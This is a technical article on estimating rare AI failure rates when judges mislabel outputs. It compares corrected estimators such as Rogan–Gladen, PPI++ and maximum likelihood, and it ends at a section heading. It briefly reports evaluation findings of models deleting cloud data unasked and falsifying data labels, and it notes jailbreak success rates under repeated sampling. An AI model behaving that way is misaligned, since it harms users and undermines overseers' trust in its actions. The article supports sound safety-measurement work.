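# Estimating rare failure rates of AI models from mislabelled data: robust statistics and maximum likelihood compared

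## Rare failure rates and what mislabelled outputs do to them

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that show some harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for a crime, an invented fact, or an action the user never authorised. Developers estimate it by sampling outputs, labelling each one as a failure or not, and counting the failures. Current models often fail on fewer than one output in a thousand, so a typical sample contains few failures or none. Some labels are also wrong, because another AI model or a busy human reviewer usually assigns them. When labelling mistakes are as common as failures, they affect the count at least as much as the model's actual failures do.

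Statisticians have two broad ways of estimating a quantity from data that contain mistakes. Maximum likelihood uses an explicit model of how the mistakes arise and picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, so it requires knowing a good deal about the labeller. Robust statistics limits how far any one observation can move the result, which is meant to protect the estimate from mistakes that nobody has described in advance. How well this works for rare failures depends on the number of false alarms.

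### Small rates at large scale

A failure rate of one in a million still matters when a model is widely used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that fails at this rate and receives a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day, and at the same rate, each billion would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

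Small samples can miss rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Many requests evidently have a low but positive elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a given prompt is a failure.

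Developers now publish rates in this range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks with Astra. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drew 73 flags (0.135%) on the same tasks. In the same document, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research job.

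*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports how often automated graders flagged turns in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 turns, the graders flagged 3.7 for self-harm content, 110.2 for sexual content and 322.3 for fabricated facts.

Even with perfect labels, measuring rates this small takes many outputs. The relative standard error of a count is about one over the square root of the number of failures found, so an evaluator who wants a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 failures. That takes about 100,000 outputs at a failure rate of 0.1%, and about 100 million at a rate of one in a million.

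Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, sampled 2,000 completions from a small model before and after a security fine-tune and typically saw no failures in either case. Zero failures in 2,000 samples is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any failure rate up to about 0.15%. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to confirm that the fine-tune had made failures rarer, so they propose measuring a deliberately worsened model, which takes fewer samples, and extrapolating back.

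### Judges, gold labels and the apparent rate

All those sample sizes assume the labels are correct. In practice, the labels come from a judge, which is an automated classifier or language model that reads each output and marks it as a failure or a pass. Evaluators check the judge against gold labels, which they treat as the truth. Gold labels come from a more expensive and more reliable source, usually a careful human reviewer.

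Two numbers describe how well a judge does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. Writing θ for the true failure rate, the share of all outputs that the judge flags is

apparent rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, which is good by most standards, labels 100,000 outputs from a model with a failure rate θ of 0.1%. The sample contains 100 real failures, of which the judge flags 90. It also contains 99,900 harmless outputs, of which the judge wrongly flags about 500. The total is about 590 flags, so the apparent failure rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. Only 15% of the flagged outputs are real failures.

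Collecting more outputs does not help. The number of flags has a standard error of about 24, so a standard 95% interval around the apparent rate runs from roughly 0.54% to 0.64%. The true rate is about twenty standard errors below the estimate. With a million outputs, the interval would be narrower but would still exclude the true rate.

The published figures above are also apparent rates. Williams and colleagues note that their rates describe the output of fixed grading procedures, which OpenAI has validated but which may be imperfect. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an earlier case from the system card of OpenAI's model o1, where a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone how many of the flags were correct.

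### Why false positives dominate

Dividing the apparent rate by θ and subtracting one gives its relative error:

relative error = FPR/θ − (1 − TPR + FPR).

This formula comes from Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The paper estimates what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, goes to content that breaks the platform's rules. Users rather than an AI model produce this content, but the algebra is the same.

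Missed failures contribute the term 1 − TPR, which does not depend on θ. A judge that misses 10% of failures lowers the estimate by 10% whether failures are common or rare, and even a judge that misses all of them cannot push the relative error below −100%. The false-positive term, FPR/θ, has no such limit because it grows tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold.

Here is the judge from the example applied to models with different failure rates:

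| True failure rate θ | Apparent rate | Share of flags that are real | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.45% | 95% | −5.5% |
| 1% | 1.40% | 65% | +40% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 15% | +490% |
| 0.01% | 0.509% | 1.8% | +4,990% |
| 0.0001% | 0.500% | 0.02% | about +500,000% |

The apparent rate is too high when the true failure rate θ is below FPR/(1 − TPR + FPR), which is about 4.8% for this judge, and too low when θ is above it. Far below that point, the apparent rate stays close to the FPR and hardly changes with θ. A developer who cut the failure rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, would see about nine fewer flags per 100,000 outputs, while chance alone typically moves the count by more than twice that.

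When failures are rare, lowering the FPR therefore matters far more than raising the TPR. If the TPR of the judge in the example fell from 90% to 50%, the apparent rate would move only from 0.59% to 0.55%. If its FPR instead fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the apparent rate would drop to 0.19%. That is still almost double the true rate because, as Dobi and colleagues note, an FPR equal to the failure rate makes about half of all flags false.

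Pinterest bases several working rules on this asymmetry. Its staff write the judge's instructions to minimise false positives without letting the TPR fall below a set minimum. They treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the flags with the most weight. They publish the uncorrected rate until the FPR reaches about a tenth of it, then correct for the judge's errors by solving the equation for θ. In the running example, the FPR is 85% of the apparent rate, far above that threshold.

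False flags also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the monitor behind the GPT-6 Astra figures wrongly flagged 0.03% of tasks from each model, or about 16 tasks apiece. That would leave about 18 real flags for Astra and 57 for its predecessor, a fall of more than two thirds, compared with 53% in the raw counts. If the monitor erred more often on one model than on the other, the comparison could shift in either direction. According to OpenAI, every flag so far at the monitor's highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, has been either a mistake or part of a synthetic test of the monitor.

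### How often judges and human reviewers err

Pinterest keeps the absolute error rates of its labellers confidential but publishes the differences between them. Experts first decided the correct labels for sets of items in two policy areas, A and B. Dobi and colleagues then compared several AI models, and majority votes of three labellers, with a single review by a trained but non-expert professional. In area A, the false positive rate of GPT-5 with a baseline prompt was 4.5 percentage points higher than the single reviewer's, while that of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort was 2.7 points lower.

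The differences set floors under the absolute rates, because no error rate can be negative. If GPT-5.4's FPR is 2.7 points below the human's, the human's must be at least 2.7%, and GPT-5's at least 7.2%. The same reasoning gives a minimum for every labeller:

| Labeller | Area A: FPR at least | Area A: misses at least | Area B: FPR at least | Area B: misses at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
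| Majority of three humans | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, baseline prompt | 7.2% | 12.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Majority of three AI labels | 0% | 9.0% | 1.9% | 8.6% |

The true rates may be well above these minimums, and a zero in the table means only that the comparison gives no minimum above zero. One trained human in area A wrongly flags at least 27 harmless items per thousand, which is 27 times the failure rate in the running example, so a single human review is a poor gold label for rare events. The table also shows a trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. In area A, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning share the lowest FPR of any single model but miss many violations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro catches the most violations but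 raises more false alarms.

These rates seem hard to reconcile with the published failure rates. If a judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary outputs, its apparent rate could not fall much below 2.7%. Yet OpenAI's monitor flagged only 0.063% of coding tasks at the serious level. Since false flags are at most all of the flags, the monitor's FPR on those tasks is at most about 0.06%, or 0.09% allowing for sampling error. By the same argument, the self-harm grader used by Williams and colleagues wrongly flags at most about 4 turns in 100,000.

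Different judges and policies surely account for some of this gap. The rest plausibly comes from differences in the material being judged. Most ordinary traffic, such as a request for a pasta recipe, clearly doesn't violate the policy, and a judge passes it easily. A test set built to challenge a judge would normally contain many more hard cases. If so, an FPR measured on a test set can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred when applied to ordinary traffic.

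The low ceilings on the FPR are less reassuring than they look, because the ratio of FPR to θ matters, not the FPR alone, and a low apparent rate puts the same ceiling on true flags as on false ones. Even an excellent FPR of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean that every self-harm flag was false.

### Three patterns of error

A judge's average FPR does not settle how its mistakes affect an estimate. It matters which outputs attract them.

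A judge's errors are constant when every harmless output has the same chance of a false flag, every failure has the same chance of a miss, and the mistakes are independent of one another. Those two chances then describe the judge completely. Machine-learning researchers call the core of this assumption class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) defends it as reasonable because a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". The paper reports that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten benchmark test sets, but that figure is dated and doesn't show how accurate current judges are. The assumption remains common because it keeps the mathematics simple.

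Some outputs are usually harder to judge than others, so the chance of a labelling error depends on the output. Expert reviewers at Pinterest typically find that false positives are close to the policy line and rarely plainly innocent. Dobi and colleagues show that the equation for the apparent rate still holds, provided that TPR and FPR are averages over the population being measured. In their case, these averages weight each item by its number of views. The averages change whenever the mix of outputs does.

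In the running example, suppose 5% of the harmless outputs are borderline, with an FPR of 8.1%, and the other 95% have an FPR of 0.1%. The average is still 0.5%. If an evaluator checks the judge on harmless outputs, half of them borderline, the measured FPR is 4.1%. Applied to 100,000 outputs, that rate would imply about 4,100 false flags, but the judge raised only 590 flags in all. Or suppose the developer releases a new model that has the same failure rate but writes twice as many borderline outputs. The average FPR rises to 0.9%, and the apparent failure rate rises from 0.59% to 0.99%. Pinterest guards against the first problem by drawing its validation items from the same random sample it uses for the measurement, so that the averages refer to the right population.

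Errors cluster by prompt when a judge that misreads one answer to a prompt tends to misread the others. For example, a judge might flag every answer to a request for the plot of a crime novel, because every answer describes a murder. Suppose the 100,000 outputs come from 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each, and all 500 false flags fall on five prompts where the judge flags everything. The average FPR is still 0.5%. But the number of such prompts in a fresh sample would vary by about two either way, and each adds 100 false flags. The count of false flags would therefore vary by about 220, compared with 22 if the mistakes were independent. An evaluator who treated the outputs as independent would report an error margin roughly ten times too small.

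Clustering also changes what an evaluator can infer about a judge from its flags. In the experiment with 10,000 samples per request, the judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers on 17.9% of requests. If the judge made independent mistakes at a constant rate, its FPR on those answers could not be much above 0.002%, because a higher rate would produce false flags on more than 17.9% of requests. Clustered mistakes allow a much higher FPR. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of the answers to one request in a hundred would have an average FPR of 0.05%, 25 times that limit, while affecting only 1% of requests. Angell and colleagues define harm by the judge's verdict, so this matters only to readers who take their figures as rates of real harm.

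### Likelihood

Maximum likelihood handles this kind of error by including it in the model. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value were true, and the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) returns the value with the highest likelihood. With perfect labels and 100 failures in 100,000 independent outputs, the likelihood of a failure rate θ is proportional to θ^100 × (1 − θ)^99,900. It peaks at θ = 0.1%, the observed share of failures. The same data are about 20 trillion times less probable at θ = 0.2%.

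When the model is correct and the sample is large, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) has the smallest variance that any approximately unbiased estimator can reach. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) takes this classical theorem as the starting point for the alternatives. In the perfect-label case, the MLE's standard error is 0.01 percentage points, and no method can improve on that without outside information.

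The guarantee holds only when the data fit the model. An error model is the set of assumptions about how labels go wrong. An evaluator who reports the apparent rate as the failure rate is also using maximum likelihood, with an error model in which the judge never errs. That model is misspecified for the running example, meaning that its assumptions are false whatever value θ takes. The estimator therefore returns 0.59% with a narrow interval, whereas a model with the correct TPR and FPR would give estimates centred on 0.1%.

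### Contamination and influence

Robust statistics is designed for data that may not all fit the assumed model. In a 1964 paper, Peter Huber supposed that a share ε of the data, the contamination, comes from an arbitrary unknown source, and looked for estimators that stay accurate whatever that source is. In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Frank Hampel based a second approach on the influence function, which measures how much an estimate changes, per unit of contamination, when a small amount of contamination is added at a given point.

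The mean and the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are both 4. If a typing error turns the 6 into 600, the mean jumps to 122.8 and the median stays at 4. The influence function of the mean at a point x is the distance from x to the true mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. The influence function of the median takes only two values, one for points above the centre and one for points below. Loh shows that its size is one over twice the density of the data at the median, or about 1.25 for a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with standard deviation 1). The median therefore has bounded influence, meaning that no single observation, however extreme, can move it by more than a fixed amount.

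The influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination. The breakdown point describes the effect of large amounts, and is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. It is effectively zero for the mean, since one bad value can shift the mean by any amount, and about one half for the median. If two of the five numbers are bad, the median still lies within the range of the good ones, but a third bad value can move it outside that range. If 10% of a large normal sample comes from elsewhere, the median shifts by at most 0.14 standard deviations, even when all the bad values lie on the same side.

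This protection makes estimates less precise on clean data. Statisticians measure the loss by efficiency, which is the variance of the MLE divided by the variance of the other estimator. For normal data, the MLE of the centre is the mean. The median has an efficiency of 64%, so it needs about 157 observations to match the precision of a mean of 100. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It treats observations near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of those further out.

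Whether a label counts as contaminated depends on the assumed model. Under a model with perfect labels, the running example contains about 510 contaminated labels, the 500 false flags and the 10 misses, so ε is about 0.5%. If the model includes the judge's true TPR and FPR, the same data contain no contamination. Contamination of 0.5% would barely shift the median of a bell curve, but here it is five times the failure rate that the evaluator wants to estimate. A false flag also can't be spotted by its size, as the 600 among the five numbers can, because it is recorded as a 1 like any correct flag.

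## Maximum likelihood when the judge's errors are modelled

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can include those errors in the likelihood and estimate the true failure rate from the apparent rate. With exact values for the TPR and FPR, this takes one line of algebra. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both from a small set of gold labels. Several estimators combine that set with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled, and the best of them are equally precise in large samples. For rare failures, though, they are only slightly more precise than an estimate from the gold labels alone.

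### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The apparent rate is TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ), the correct flags plus the false ones. Collecting the terms in θ gives

apparent rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

This is a straight line that starts at the FPR, for a model that never fails, and has a slope of TPR − FPR. Solving for θ gives

estimated θ = (apparent rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the TPR and FPR fixed, its result is also the maximum likelihood estimate, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. The formula returns the θ at which the model's apparent rate equals the observed rate, and the likelihood peaks at that θ.

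In the running example, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, and it flags 590 of 100,000 outputs. The formula subtracts 500, the number of flags expected if every output were harmless, which leaves 90. Dividing by 0.895, the difference between the TPR and the FPR, gives about 101 failures, or a failure rate of 0.1%. The correction removes the bias, but the false flags still add noise. The standard error is 0.027 percentage points, compared with 0.010 for perfect labels, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.15%.

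### The joint likelihood

Evaluators rarely know the TPR and FPR in advance. Suppose that a careful reviewer adds gold labels to a further 10,000 outputs, drawn at random from the same model, and that the judge labels these outputs too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write down a single likelihood for both sets. Each output falls into one of six groups:

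| Gold label | Judge's label | Typical count | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Flag | 9 | θ × TPR |
| Failure | Pass | 1 | θ × (1 − TPR) |
| Harmless | Flag | 50 | (1 − θ) × FPR |
| Harmless | Pass | 9,940 | (1 − θ) × (1 − FPR) |
| None | Flag | 590 | θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR |
| None | Pass | 99,410 | 1 minus the line above |

The log-likelihood is the sum, over the six rows, of each row's count times the logarithm of its probability. The MLE is the combination of θ, TPR and FPR that maximizes this sum.

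The probability of an output with a gold label is the chance of its true class times the chance of the judge's verdict given that class. The two failure rows give only a rough estimate of the TPR, because they contain just 10 outputs. The two harmless rows give an estimate of the FPR. The share of failures in these four rows, which make up the gold set, is a direct estimate of θ. Without a gold label, a correct flag looks the same as a false one, so the fifth row adds their probabilities. The last two rows give a precise estimate of the apparent rate but cannot separate real failures from false alarms.

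Shen and colleagues call this estimator unconstrained maximum likelihood, to distinguish it from their own version, which restricts the TPR and FPR to a plausible range.

A simpler method estimates the TPR and FPR from the gold set and puts them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. This discards useful information, because the estimate no longer depends directly on how many failures the reviewer found. In the example, its standard error is 0.084 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for counting the failures in the gold set and ignoring the judge.

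### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the gold labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the draw. If the gold set happens to contain more flagged outputs than usual, it probably also contains more failures than usual, so the estimate should come down a little. The general formula, from a refinement called PPI++, is

estimated θ = failure rate in the gold set + λ × (apparent rate in the judge-only set − apparent rate in the gold set).

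The two apparent rates have the same expected value, so for any fixed λ the adjustment averages zero and adds no bias. The choice of λ affects only the variance. The original PPI sets λ to 1, which treats each surplus flag as a surplus failure. That is far too much when only 15% of flags are real. PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance:

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of flagged outputs that are failures − share of passed outputs that are failures),

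where m is the number of gold-labelled outputs and n the number that only the judge has labelled. In the example, λ is about 0.14.

### The efficient influence function

Chen and colleagues also derive an estimator from the efficient influence function, a tool for finding the most precise estimator that a given set of assumptions allows. For a judge that answers yes or no, it works as follows:

1. In the gold set, find the share of failures among flagged outputs (9 of 59, or 15.3%) and among passed outputs (1 of 9,941, or 0.01%).
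2. Give each of the 110,000 outputs the share that matches its judge label, as an estimated probability of failure.
3. Average these probabilities. Here 0.59% of outputs have a probability of 15.3% and the rest have 0.01%, so the average is 0.1%.
4. Add the average difference between the gold labels and the estimated probabilities in the gold set.

The last step changes nothing here, because the probabilities are averages of the gold labels. If the judge instead returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 5, and the evaluator fits a smooth curve from scores to probabilities, the step corrects the curve's average error.

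The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance, so it gives the most precise estimator if the data are sound. It does not make the estimator robust, because it does not limit how far one observation can move the result. With 10,000 gold labels, the estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.11% if the reviewer mistakes one harmless, unflagged output for a failure. Ten such mistakes raise it to 0.20%.

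Chen and colleagues prove that the efficient estimator, PPI++ with the best λ and unconstrained maximum likelihood all have the same asymptotic (large-sample) variance. Plain PPI has a larger variance, and plug-in Rogan–Gladen a larger one still. The first three match because two yes-or-no labels can combine in only four ways, and a model with three parameters can reproduce any set of frequencies for them (such a model is called saturated). If λ uses the shares observed in the gold set, these three methods return exactly the same number.

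The differences between the methods show up when the gold set is slightly unlucky. Suppose it contains 61 false flags instead of 50, an excess that chance produces about 7% of the time:

| Estimator | Estimate with 50 false flags | Estimate with 61 false flags | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.032 |
| Plug-in Rogan–Gladen | 0.100% | −0.023% | 0.084 |
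| Plain PPI | 0.100% | −0.010% | 0.075 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, MLE | 0.100% | 0.087% | 0.030 |

The simulations by Chen and colleagues show the same ordering. They used 2,000 outputs, gold labels for 1% to 10% of them, and judges that labelled each class correctly 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With the weakest judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

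The paper also tests the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Nominal 90% intervals from the three best methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. None of the paper's tests involved rare events, since the lowest rate in the simulations was 10%.

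*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the gold set has a different failure rate from the outputs under study, provided that the TPR and FPR are the same in both. This is an advantage for rare failures, because evaluators may deliberately enrich a gold set with failures to measure the TPR. If half the gold set in the example were failures, plain PPI would return about 5.3% instead of 0.1%. The joint likelihood above also assumes a random gold set. For an enriched one, the evaluator has to drop θ from the first four rows, and the MLE then reduces to plug-in Rogan–Gladen.

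### How much the judge's labels add

Shen and colleagues give the large-sample variance of unconstrained maximum likelihood in a convenient form:

variance = θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − n/(n + m) × ρ²].

The first factor is the variance from the gold labels alone. The bracket is the saving from the judge, and it depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this quantity as the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. For yes-or-no labels,

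ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × θ(1 − θ) / [apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate)].

In the running example, (TPR − FPR)² is 0.801, θ(1 − θ) is 0.000999, and the denominator is 0.005895 × 0.994105, or 0.00586, so ρ² is about 0.137. As n grows without limit, n/(n + m) approaches 1, so adding judge labels can reduce the variance by at most about 14% and the standard error by about 7%. The evaluator could get the same benefit by raising the number of gold labels from 10,000 to about 11,600.

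Counting failures in the gold set shows where the limit comes from. With gold labels alone, the evaluator expects 10 failures, and the variance of that count is also about 10. With unlimited judge labels, the evaluator also learns the exact apparent rate, which removes the variance from drawing too many or too few flagged outputs, but still doesn't know how many of the flagged outputs are failures. The gold set contains about 59 flagged outputs, each with a 15% chance of being a failure, which leaves a variance of about 7.6. The failures that the judge missed add another 1.0, so the total is 8.6, or 86% of the original variance.

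The same judge is far more useful when failures are common:

| True failure rate θ | Share of flags that are real | ρ², the largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 84% |
| 1% | 65% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.016% |

The last two columns nearly match once failures are rare. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) proves why, for a classifier that predicts power failures. As the event becomes rarer, ρ² approaches the TPR times the share of flagged cases that are real failures, as long as that share does not shrink to zero. If the FPR stays fixed, the share does shrink to zero, and ρ² falls in proportion to θ.

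A classifier can therefore remove much of the variance even when failures are rare. In the grid simulations, outage probabilities ranged from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the best classifier still removed about 60% of the variance. For the judge in the running example, cutting the FPR from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise ρ² from 0.14 to 0.58, while raising the TPR to 100% would raise it only to 0.17.

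### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty about the judge as well as the uncertainty in the apparent rate. Lee and colleagues build theirs on the plug-in Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let A be the apparent rate, and let the gold set contain m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ failures. The variance is then approximately

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

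The three terms in the numerator come from the apparent rate, the FPR and the TPR. In the running example, the FPR term makes up 88% of the numerator, the apparent-rate term 10% and the TPR term less than 2%.

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small samples, especially when an observed rate is 0% or 100%. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind the TPR and to those behind the FPR, and about two of each to the count of flags. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut off any part below 0 or above 1.

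They tested the method on simulated data from a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulation had 1,000 answers labelled only by the judge and 200 gold labels, and the true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Over 10,000 repetitions at each step, the method's 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

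On human preference votes for six chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

These results support the method for common outcomes. The simulations include a rate of exactly zero but no other rate below 5%, where rare failures lie. In the running example, with 590 flags and the typical gold set, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0.29%. A standard exact interval computed from the gold set alone, which contains 10 failures, runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. It is less than half as wide and excludes zero.

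Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which plug-in Rogan–Gladen, with unlimited judge labels, has a lower variance than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot votes met these conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The judge in the running example meets them only if the failure rate is above about 0.7%. At 0.1%, the corrected estimate has 6.3 times the variance of an estimate from the gold labels alone.

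The evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing the ratio of harmless outputs to failures among the gold labels. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's error rates from a small pilot, then collecting more labels for the class that contributes more uncertainty. For the judge in the running example, their rule gives about 38 harmless outputs per failure, whereas a random sample contains 999 per failure on average.

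### Where the correction breaks down

All of the problems below can occur when the error model is correct.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate falls below the FPR. In the running example with 10,000 gold labels, this happens in roughly 12% of samples. Even an evaluator who knew the exact TPR and FPR would get a negative estimate from 100,000 outputs about a third of the time if the true failure rate were 0.01%.

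The usual remedy for a negative estimate is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a comparison of human and AI peer reviews, where an AI classifier decides whether items from different reviews are similar. The corrected rate is set to zero whenever the apparent rate is below the classifier's FPR of 3.2%. That FPR comes from only 94 labelled pairs, so the true value could plausibly lie between under 1% and about 9%. A zero reported this way means that the method could not detect anything above the false alarms, but readers may easily take it to mean that the true rate is zero.

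A small gap between the TPR and the FPR causes a different problem, because the formula divides by this gap, known as Youden's J. A gap of 0.1 multiplies every error in the numerator by ten. If the gap is zero, the judge flags failures and harmless outputs equally often, and its labels contain no information about θ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges that graded answers to exam questions. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics. In biology, it was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, when Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B.

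PPI++ works better with a weak judge, because λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the gold labels. Fiedler recommends that evaluators check and report J before they trust any corrected estimate. This check is not enough for rare failures, since the judge in the running example has a high J of 0.895 and still adds very little to the gold labels.

The gold set can also contain no failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this happens in 37% of random gold sets of 1,000 outputs. The evaluator then cannot estimate the TPR, so plug-in Rogan–Gladen gives no estimate. If PPI++ and the efficient estimator take λ and the failure shares from that gold set, they return zero however many outputs the judge has flagged.

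The most extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, mainly in simulated conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed or failed each conversation, and human reviewers read the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two, a recall of 22% with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check had flagged none, a recall of 0% with an upper limit of about 14%.

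When the apparent rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever the TPR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate. This is right for their check, which may have caught none of these defects, but too strong in general. If a check reliably caught 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would limit the share of defective ones to about 18%.

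Much of the fault lay in how the developers had connected the system. In 125 of a later set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check noted a suspected bug, but the pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on its notes or scores. Testing the language model separately would have given a far higher TPR, so an evaluator should measure the TPR of the whole pipeline that produces the flags.

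Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a similar check flagged 10% of conversations, with a recall of 18% to 22% and an FPR of 0% to 5%, the corrected defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. They present this range as an illustration because they did not measure the FPR, and they measured recall over recurring problems rather than single conversations. Still, it shows how much a corrected rate can vary when the evaluator knows the judge's error rates only roughly.

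### When correcting increases the total error

Statisticians often judge an estimator by its mean squared error, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. Correcting for misclassification reduces the bias but usually increases the variance, so the mean squared error can rise. Luan, Pan and colleagues found this in simulations based on a survey of farm injuries (*Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome*, 2005). The survey recorded injuries by telephone, with a TPR of 69% and an average FPR of 1.7%, and the analysis related injuries to age, sex and hours of farm work.

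In simulated samples of 1,000 people, with around 37 injuries per sample, the correction gave less accurate estimates than no correction, even though it used the right error model. The mean squared error rose from 0.050 to 0.133 for the effect of sex and from 0.026 to 0.043 for the effect of hours worked. With about 540 injuries per sample, the two methods were roughly equal, with the correction slightly ahead for hours worked. Luan and colleagues conclude that the data supported correction only above about 500 injuries. They still recommend it for confidence intervals and significance tests, because an uncorrected interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

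The threshold of 500 does not apply directly to a single failure rate, because the uncorrected bias differs so much between cases. For the judge in the running example, the apparent rate is correct when θ is about 4.8%, so correcting it can only add variance. When θ is 0.1%, the apparent rate is 0.49 percentage points too high. At that rate, if the evaluator already has a reasonable estimate of the TPR, gold labels for about 260 harmless outputs give a precise enough estimate of the FPR for the correction to reduce the total error.

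However, improving on the apparent rate is easy when failures are this rare. The evaluator already has gold labels, and counting the failures among them gives an unbiased estimate if the set is random. At a failure rate of 0.1%, plug-in Rogan–Gladen does much worse than this count, while PPI++ and maximum likelihood do slightly better, by 14%, the limit set by ρ².

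## Maximum likelihood when the error model is wrong

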